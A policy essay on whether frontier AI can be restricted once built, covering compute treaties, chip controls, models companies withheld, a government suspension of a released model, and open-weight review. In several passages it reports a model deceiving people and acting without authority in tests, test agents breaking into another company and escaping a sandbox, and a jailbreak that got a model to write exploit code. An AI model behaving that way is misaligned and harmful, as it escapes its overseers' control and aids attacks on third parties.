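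Deleting the model afterwards would not solve the problem, because the developer could not prove that it had done so. Training normally spreads many copies of the weights across different machines, and engineers save the model repeatedly along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and adds that a developer could keep a secret copy more easily than any outside thief could steal one. Restrictions are therefore much harder to enforce once a model has been trained, even if it has not been released.

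A few chips can serve only a few users, so anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once still needs a large cluster that inspectors could find. This helps little if the danger is a single attack. Barnett also warns that the sharp distinction between training and running a model is specific to current methods. Reasoning models do better the longer they run, and if developers get more of a model's ability from longer running time, rules on training will cover less of the risk.

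### What stopping would take

Barnett asks whether governments could still halt the development of more powerful AI if they came to think it unacceptably dangerous. The halt he describes is based on a treaty he and three colleagues proposed in 2025. States would ban training runs that use more than a set number of operations. They would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only there. They would also limit research that makes the threshold less useful, such as work on training models across scattered sites, and check one another's compliance.

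Under this regime people could keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett's definition of the phrase covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model that was very good at AI research would count even if it were otherwise harmless.

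He then lists fifteen developments that could make the regime unworkable and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer running of models | Training across scattered sites; failure of limits on research | |
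| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself unaided | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Things that people can copy or learn, such as model weights and efficient training methods, get the worst ratings. Most of the political obstacles get a milder rating, since a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them later. Barnett cites the START arms treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

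Developing a dangerous model is central to the scheme. Barnett says that eight of the other fourteen developments could lead directly to it, and that it could lead directly to both kinds of release.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, without probabilities or dates. In the table, he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, which seems inconsistent with his statement that widespread proliferation of hardware "might be effectively irreversible".

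Even if progress is "almost impossible to reverse", it may be possible to slow. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research. He thinks these limits might work because so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This would no longer hold if AI systems could do the research themselves.

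### A reply that could expire

In this defence of restriction, Barnett claims only that AI is controllable for now, and he lists the ways in which the objection could become true. If a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he writes, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible. By the formula used earlier for falling training costs, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need one chip after a little over two years at the fastest published estimate of efficiency gains, and after more than eight years at the slowest. The formula leaves out memory limits, which would probably make both times longer.

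He also says that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, predict a model's abilities before training it, or measure whether it could set off dangerous research by itself. He concludes that governments should act early, since clear signals may come too late.

A sceptic can argue from the same uncertainty that governments may already have passed the point of no return, since nobody can see it, and that the burden of restriction would then bring no benefit. The advice to act before the evidence arrives could also be given at any time, and would have been just as valid five years ago. In response, Barnett recommends measures short of a halt, such as keeping track of chips, building location checks into new ones, and renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them hardware. He says that these would impose relatively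 small costs but gives no estimate. A university that wanted its own machines would consider the costs larger.

Events since spring have cast doubt on his assumption that existing models are safe enough to leave alone. In April, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research (compressing two years of progress into one), but it held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattack, its first model to receive that rating.

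It is debatable whether either model would meet Barnett's definition. If one did, then by his own argument governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

### Models that companies held back

Companies did hold models back in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic published a report on Mythos Preview and announced that it would not put the model on general sale. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

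Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

Anthropic had never meant to keep such models private for good. In its April announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company said it eventually wanted users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". Nine weeks after the system card, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted users. Requests to Fable 5 for help with certain cyber,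 biology or chemistry tasks go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would release Astra widely but at first open the most advanced cyber functions only to selected testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them.

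In both cases the public uses a model that has the dangerous capability, and refusals and filters limit access to it imperfectly. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters catch some of the rest, but this is a weaker restriction than not offering the model at all.

At the end of September OpenAI shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model deceived people more than Astra had and did things it had no authority to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its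 developers and users intend.

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. On 30 November Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

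These decisions refute the idea that companies always release whatever they build, but they don't show that an unreleased model is harmless. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

Over the summer, agents working on one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold until 28 August. So a developer can interrupt training as well as release, though this interruption was brief.

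### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A direct test of whether a released model can be withdrawn came three days after Fable 5's release. On 12 June, the US government issued Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every customer, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationalities in real time.

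The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

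Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the genie objection was correct about the capability that alarmed the government, because people without Fable 5 could still do the same thing with several other models, at least one of them Chinese. However, this account comes from the company that had the most to gain from it, and Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern.

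The objection was wrong about access. A single letter ended the use of a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company complied the same day. The pause also gave Anthropic time to train a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The filter applied to all users at once because they all reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's service or a cloud partner's.

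Nobody could do that to an open-weight model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the day after the order, which they call the market's reply. Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. But if someone had found an equally worrying jailbreak in GLM-5.2 a week later, no government could have suspended the copies already on people's machines, and Z.ai could not have fixed them.

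### Chips, legal and smuggled

A government that wants to act before a model exists has to control chips, so it matters whether Dally was right that no nation or company holds a chokepoint. The supply chain is evidence against his claim. Barnett writes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines those factories need. Dally told the senators that NVIDIA was not the only company making such chips, but his point concerns companies that design and sell chips. If those companies depend on the same few factories, whoever controls the factories has power over all of them.

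Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls the supply chain "a chokepoint governments can actually grip". It also cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who warns that technology eventually spreads past any chokepoint and that export controls only buy time.

Finding chips that someone has already sold is much harder than counting new ones at the factory. Barnett cites a March 2026 CNN report that prosecutors had charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to China. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips, well within Barnett's range for training a frontier model. The charge is only an allegation, and smuggled chips may go to many buyers who never pool them. Still, if one alleged scheme could involve that many chips, a tracking system could miss enough of them to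 matter.

Chips also spread with official permission. Barnett also cites a Reuters report from May that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying the chip, which was better than anything they could get at home, because Beijing wanted them to use Chinese products. This supports Dally's critics in the short run, since the best chips still came from American designers, but it supports Dally over a longer period, because a large country was accepting worse chips to remove the chokepoint.

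Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that three years of American chip controls failed because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. That inference is weak because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and distillation and published methods let a developer catch up using fewer chips. At most, the narrowing shows that chip controls do not stop trailing developers from closing the gap, which leaves open whether the controls could stop anyone from taking the lead.

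### Training without a big data centre

The case for controlling training depends on training happening at one large site. With distributed training, developers would instead split the work among many small clusters in different locations, which exchange updates over ordinary networks. The total computing needed stays large, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

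Barnett names training a model on scattered computers as one of the main ways to evade the regime he describes, and notes that frontier companies and smaller groups both keep publishing research on it. One 2026 paper he cites describes training a language model with 72 billion weights over the internet, on computers whose owners did not have to trust one another. Kimi K2 is much larger, with about a trillion weights, and the difference in computing is greater than the difference in weights. Scattered training has so far trailed the frontier by a wide margin, though that may not last.

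Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for the traffic that such training produces. All of these measures would put more people under observation, and Barnett admits that competent adversaries might disguise their traffic. Hartzog warned senators about this sort of surveillance in 2023. The most persuasive form of the objection here is a modified one, that a restriction could work only with surveillance that free societies would refuse to accept. How much surveillance it would take depends on how small a cluster can be and still be dangerous, which nobody has measured.

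### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Among other things, it would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to most of the world. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the starting threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

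The officials who drafted the rule accepted the genie objection where it was strongest. They exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it was above the threshold. The controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone released a more powerful open one. Five days after the rule appeared, DeepSeek released R1, which by outside estimates had needed only a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

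The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a second tier. It did not argue that weights were impossible to control. The episode is poor evidence for either side because the rule was never applied, so nobody learned whether companies could have kept weights from crossing borders. This is also why Graylin and Rosenwasser can call the Fable 5 order the first American export control on a model, although an earlier one had existed on paper.

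### Who is bound

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview bound no other company. A footnote in the model's report states that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the decision, so the company could have sold the model to everyone without breaking a law or a promise. This is the main complaint of Just Security, which argues that people were relieved when they should have been protected, and that no government could have stopped the release. The June directive showed within two months that a government could, though it had to use an export law rather than one written for unsafe models.

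Voluntary restraint spreads to some extent. OpenAI and Google both limited access to powerful models after Anthropic did. But companies also restrain themselves under pressure, so "voluntary" is a loose description. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the Trump administration's request to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The executive order behind the request formally only invited companies to submit models for review. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had closed down a competitor's flagship product, and its managers almost certainly knew about that.

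Developers outside this circle did not face that pressure. Anthropic, the company restricting its own model, in effect made a version of step 4 itself when it forecast 6 to 12 months, and that forecast may have been too long. In August, two months after the forecast, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in the browser-attack test that Kumari reported. Holding Mythos Preview back gave the Glasswing partners months to find and repair flaws, but it did not stop Z.ai from publishing its model.

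A law could bind more companies. A proposal in Just Security would let regulators test a finished model and pause its release if it could cause harm above a set level. Anthropic said in its June statement that it also supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Such a power would have covered Mythos Preview. But it would apply only once a model existed, and by Barnett's reasoning control is easiest before then. An American law also would not apply to Z.ai in Beijing.

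China already requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who report that more than 700 generative models had done so by the end of 2025. The government with authority over DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai therefore already reviews models before the public can use them. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a company that only publishes weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no example of Beijing using it to keep weights private because of what a model could do in an attack.

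## What partial control can achieve

Most of the restrictions that companies and governments have tried don't cover everyone. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, for example, but it had no control over what Z.ai published. Contrary to the genie objection, a rule with such gaps can still reduce harm by leaving fewer people with the capability, making each attempt more expensive, or giving defenders more time. How much it helps depends on numbers that people on both sides seldom state.

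### Where a restriction can act

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide deliberate misuse into four stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. Someone first acquires the capabilities, meaning the AI model and anything else they need, such as the ingredients of a poison. The person then misuses these capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and police, courts and legislators respond. A government can change who has the capabilities, limit the harm, or punish the culprit.

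Societies mostly act late in the chain, when they can see what somebody has done. A developer whose model gets a question about breaking into a computer network often can't tell whether it comes from a criminal or from the engineer who protects the network. Anderljung and Hazell concede that limits on capabilities are "often a blunt tool" for this reason. They think the case for such limits is stronger if later measures would not be enough, as with nuclear weapons, which are very hard to defend against. It is also stronger if the harm would be very large or would outweigh the benefits, as with DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from photographs of people. They also favour limits that barely affect honest users, such as an invisible mark in generated images that helps websites label fakes.

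They also give a formula for weighing a restriction. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total good from honest use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses the restriction catches, divided by the share of honest uses it catches by mistake, adjusted for how strongly it affects each. Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the good lost, so the restriction is worth having if the result is above 1.

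Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 honest uses, and each misuse does 100 times as much harm as an honest use does good. The Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of honest uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 40, so it scores 4 and is well worth having. A filter that blocks 26% of misuses and 9% of honest uses scores 0.29 and costs more than it saves. (Those were the rates at which an early OpenAI tool flagged AI-written and human-written text.)

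A ban that everyone obeyed would score only 0.1, because it would stop good and bad uses alike. If criminals obeyed it less than honest users did, as the slogan "only outlaws will have AI" suggests, the score would be lower. With 90% of honest users and 30% of criminals obeying, it would be 0.03. Under those assumptions, the ban would be worth having only if the average misuse did more than 3,000 times as much harm as the average use did good. That could be true of a model that helps people start epidemics, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that writes advertisements.

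Anderljung and Hazell think a restriction can be worthwhile even if some people get around it. In 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery program to look for poisons and got a list of over 40,000 in a few hours, on a laptop from 2015. They had built the program with public data and software, so others could build one too. Anderljung and Hazell would still limit access to such programs, because they want fewer people to be able to cause harm. They add that checks on the companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more, since someone still has to make the poison. If limits on the software stop 30% of would-be poisoners and screening of chemical orders stops half of the rest, 35% get through both. This calculation assumes that people who get past one barrier are no better than others at getting past the next, which is optimistic.

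### Fewer people with the capability

Suppose *n* people have a capability, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The 0.1% is illustrative, since nobody knows the real probability.

| People with the capability | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected number of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
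| 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10 |

Cutting the number of people with the capability from 1,000 to 500 reduces the chance of a disaster from 63% to 39%, and cutting it to 100 reduces the chance to under 10%. If 10,000 people have the capability, halving that number leaves the chance at 99%, although the expected number of disasters still falls from ten to five.

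For frequent crimes such as fraud or routine hacking, the expected number of crimes matters most, and a rule that keeps out half of the criminals prevents about half of the damage, however many criminals there were to begin with. For a catastrophe so bad that a single one is intolerable, the chance of the first matters most, and a rule that some people evade helps much only while few people have the capability. This is a problem for the case for restriction, because Anderljung and Hazell want limits on capabilities where the possible harm is greatest, and those are also the cases in which a limit that thousands of people evade achieves least. The problem supports acting early, before the number of capable people grows, and adding further barriers such as screening chemical orders, which lower each person's chance of success.

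Even with 10,000 people, halving the number delays the first disaster somewhat, on average. If the 0.1% is a chance per year, the average wait is about five weeks with 10,000 people and ten weeks with 5,000.

The table treats everyone as equally dangerous, which favours restriction. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the others are harmless. The expected number of disasters is still one, and the chance of at least one is 65%. A rule that keeps out 500 of the harmless people and none of the ten leaves that chance unchanged. If it keeps out five of the ten, the chance falls to 41%. Defenders of the objection usually believe that the most dangerous people are also the hardest to keep out. If they are right, the number of people a rule excludes is a poor measure of how much it reduces the risk.

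### Making attempts more expensive

The same formula applies to repeated attempts by one person. An attacker with $1,000, whose attempts cost $10 each and succeed 2% of the time, can make 100 attempts and has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs $50, he can make only 20, and his chance falls to 33%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how a rule can lower an attacker's chances without making success impossible. For instance, it could force people who want a banned model to find an obscure host or buy their own hardware.

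Police operations against cybercrime provide some evidence of what partial control can achieve. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has disrupted criminal services since 2024. Bumblebee, a program for delivering malicious software, returned within five months of its disruption, and two others returned within three and six months. But the security company Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods, and that the raids made them distrust one another and deal with fewer customers. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn and does not think it has failed.

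In the same newsletter he calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and writes that the genie is out of the bottle. The two judgements are consistent only if models differ from criminal services. They do differ in one respect, because police can repeatedly seize the servers that a criminal service needs, while a downloaded model needs only its owner's computer. The comparison with criminal services works better for the largest open models, because most individuals would have to run them on rented machines.

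Uren also describes a low-skilled hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Developers of closed models can detect criminals and cut them off, but this helps only when they do so.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a dangerous capability appears in a closed model. Defenders need nine months from then to protect themselves, and attackers get an open-weight equivalent after four, so attackers have five months before the defences are ready. A restriction that delays attackers by three months cuts this exposure to two months. If it also delays defenders by three months, the exposure is five months again. Until exposure reaches zero, a restriction reduces it by the delay to attackers minus the delay to defenders.

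Defences usually become ready gradually. If defenders repair their systems at a steady rate over the nine months, five ninths of the work remains when attackers arrive after four months, and two ninths when they arrive after seven. If exposure is measured by adding up the unrepaired systems month by month, the extra delay cuts it by 84%, compared with 60% in the simpler version. An early delay would be worth even more if defenders repaired the most dangerous flaws first.

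Delay protects less when new dangers keep coming. Suppose that a new capability appears every six months, attackers get each one seven months later, and the same defenders need nine months to deal with each in turn. The exposure is two months for the first capability, five for the second and eight for the third. Because the backlog keeps growing, any fixed delay eventually becomes too short.

There is evidence that restrictions slow defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. A ban on open weights would have made that harder. Selective access avoids some of this delay by giving chosen defenders access, but CEPS (2026), a Brussels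 think tank, points out that someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Lawfare adds that keeping a model private delays its benefits to everyone else and makes the developer's claims about it hard to check.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that Anthropic gained weeks of delay by withholding Mythos Preview, because the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open-weight models. Aspen Digital is more cautious, attributing the claim of comparable results to Aisle and limiting it to some open-source programs. The firms were also professionals using a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and steers it through a long task. The British and American testing institutes found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July, was significantly weaker at hacking than the latest closed models. The delay therefore probably depended on the attacker, lasting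 weeks for an expert team and months for a beginner. Just Security also reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors. Unauthorized access by one group is a much smaller failure than a public release, provided that the group doesn't pass the access on.

### Adapting instead of containing

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They argue that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they call for adaptation alongside such control.

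Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the best-known case for this approach in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new diseases, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions. But she objects to the conclusion Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew from this, that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

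Her argument depends on what a rule targets. A rule about the frontier covers the largest and most expensive systems of the time, and those stay few. A rule about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, has to cover smaller and smaller computers as the cost of reaching that capability falls. She thinks such a rule would grow more invasive and less effective every year. She has much more sympathy for chip export controls if their purpose is to limit how many countries or companies can build the largest clusters.

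Instead of indefinite control, she proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, pay for vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power companies and hospitals improve their security. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the list as a sketch.

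She still thinks restriction can help. She lists two ways to lengthen the buffer: limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and better forecasts of which dangerous capabilities are coming. She calls the existing lag between closed and open models "valuable". In the example above, she would delay the attackers a little and shorten the defenders' nine months a lot.

But defenders have not been getting much faster. Aspen Digital reports that when Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, it found 23,019 possible flaws, of which people confirmed 1,587 as serious. By 22 May, six weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 of the serious flaws, and the maintainers had repaired 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. Repairs may have sped up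 since, but at that pace the 530 alone would have taken more than ten months to fix. Aspen Digital also reports that the median time to resolve flaws listed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA as known to be exploited had risen from 32 days to 43.

Aspen Digital concludes that Washington should put less effort into restricting models and more into helping defenders. The figures support helping defenders better than they support easing restrictions. Even if repairs take longer than expected, delay is useful unless defenders do nothing with the extra time, because many systems would otherwise be open to attack when attackers got the capability.

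In biology the buffer may already have run out. Toner quoted OpenAI's early-2025 judgement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, and concluded that the time to prepare had begun. If the lag in biology was like the lag elsewhere, open models reached that level by the end of 2025, but a new kind of vaccine takes years to develop. She admits that the buffer may be too short, that new techniques could suddenly make published models better at hacking, and that several threats could arrive at once. She also says that her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which people have no comparable experience of adapting to.

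### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, makes a different case for patience in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He expects free models to become good enough at hacking that governments will eventually ban them, but he wants people who worry about AI to save their political strength until something goes wrong. He argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but overreacts once a small one has happened, so campaigners should demand action in advance only if waiting for a first "foreshock" would be too late.

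He thinks that if governments wait, they will be too late to stop a takeover by superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He expects them to act in time on hacking, after criminals have done billions of dollars of damage but long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but expects governments to act in time there too, because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero. He says AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will "ban everything" after the first AI-assisted anthrax letters.

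Alexander's plan works only if a later ban is effective, which sets him apart from people who raise the genie objection. He also weighs a benefit that the objection usually leaves out, which is that open weights are the only way for a person to own an AI outright. He would like to see whether defenders of open weights can avoid a disaster.

Alexander raises the best counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes one twice as deadly and the time it makes one a thousand times as deadly. As an illustration with invented numbers, if that interval lasts a year and someone attempts an attack every two years on average, the chance of an attempt that could serve as a warning is 39%. If AI raises the rate to four attempts a year, the chance is 98%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common as well as deadlier,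 and thinks hacking would get people's attention anyway. But a government alarmed by hacking might well respond with rules about hacking and leave biology for later.

His plan also needs governments to recognise a foreshock and act on it quickly. Aspen Digital lists several candidates from 2026. In May, Google's threat analysts identified an attack, which they believed had been developed with AI, on a previously unknown flaw. In July, the security company Sysdig reported what it took to be the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. The same month, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. No ban on open weights followed. Perhaps these incidents were too small to count as foreshocks, in which case the first one that does count will be worse. The model behind it will already be on private computers, along with every other open model released before the ban takes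 effect. Alexander's plan works only if the models that cause the first deaths are much less dangerous than the ones a ban would stop.

### Reviewing open models before release

The third position is to inspect open-weight models before release. The Trump administration's voluntary review of advanced models apparently leaves them out. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that they should go through the same review, and that the government should ban those that fail.

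An obvious objection is that reviewing a model's safeguards is pointless if anyone who downloads the model can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by distilling the models or by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new examples. This is the weaker part of his case, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close the accounts behind them, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

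MacCarthy's better point is that ordinary users, who leave the safeguards in place, also face risks. Cybersecurity researchers say Kimi K3 escaped its test environment even though no one had modified it for crime. In August, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse Meta from the testing that a closed model would get.

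For deliberate misuse, a review would have to test the model without its safeguards, because that is the version criminals would use. The result could then decide whether the developer may publish at all. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes something similar, in which developers may open a model only as far as they can demonstrate its safety. Its precedent is OpenAI, which in 2025 promised to test a forthcoming open-weight model against its own safety framework and then postponed the release, citing safety. The paper also gives a reason for doubt. Anthropic had flagged its Opus 4 as a possible aid to chemical and biological weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which did better on general benchmarks, was free to download. General benchmarks don't measure that danger, but a review that binds only some developers would let the others publish similar models.

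For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 safety measures. Between 70% and 86% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that assessing a model before deployment would reduce that risk. But they answered on the assumption that the law required the measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, and the survey had no separate question about open weights. The result is evidence that review is sensible where it can be enforced, but whether it can be enforced is the point in dispute.

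MacCarthy says that bad actors would have to find a banned model on a platform such as Hugging Face or run it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He overstates this, since Meta's first LLaMA model spread from a public forum in 2023, and a Chinese developer could host its own weights in China. A ban would still make large models harder to get and run, and would stop most businesses from using them. MacCarthy compares it to bans on guns and on child sexual abuse images, which governments keep even though criminals break them. The images are the closer comparison because they are also files that anyone can copy. But each copy of an image does its own harm, so removing half of them does a lot of good. If the fear is a single catastrophic attack, as in the table above, removing half the copies of a model may do very little. MacCarthy sees developers and servers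 abroad as the main problem, and wants the United States to make safety review a condition of selling in its market and to seek China's cooperation.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have tried partial control on a large scale before, with nuclear weapons. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, now counts nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

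Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he forecast the spread of nuclear weapons only "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed on a partial test ban that summer, though France, the fourth nuclear power, refused to sign it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Control was only partial, as five countries have joined the original four, but someone who had told Kennedy that the genie was out of the bottle would have been wrong about how many would follow.

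The usual explanation for why nuclear weapons can be controlled is that the essential material is scarce. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call making fissile material the hardest step in building a bomb. A state has to produce plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, for instance in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the useful isotope. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says this physical bottleneck made control enforceable, though it still took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. AI models have no such bottleneck once trained, so some critics reject the comparison.

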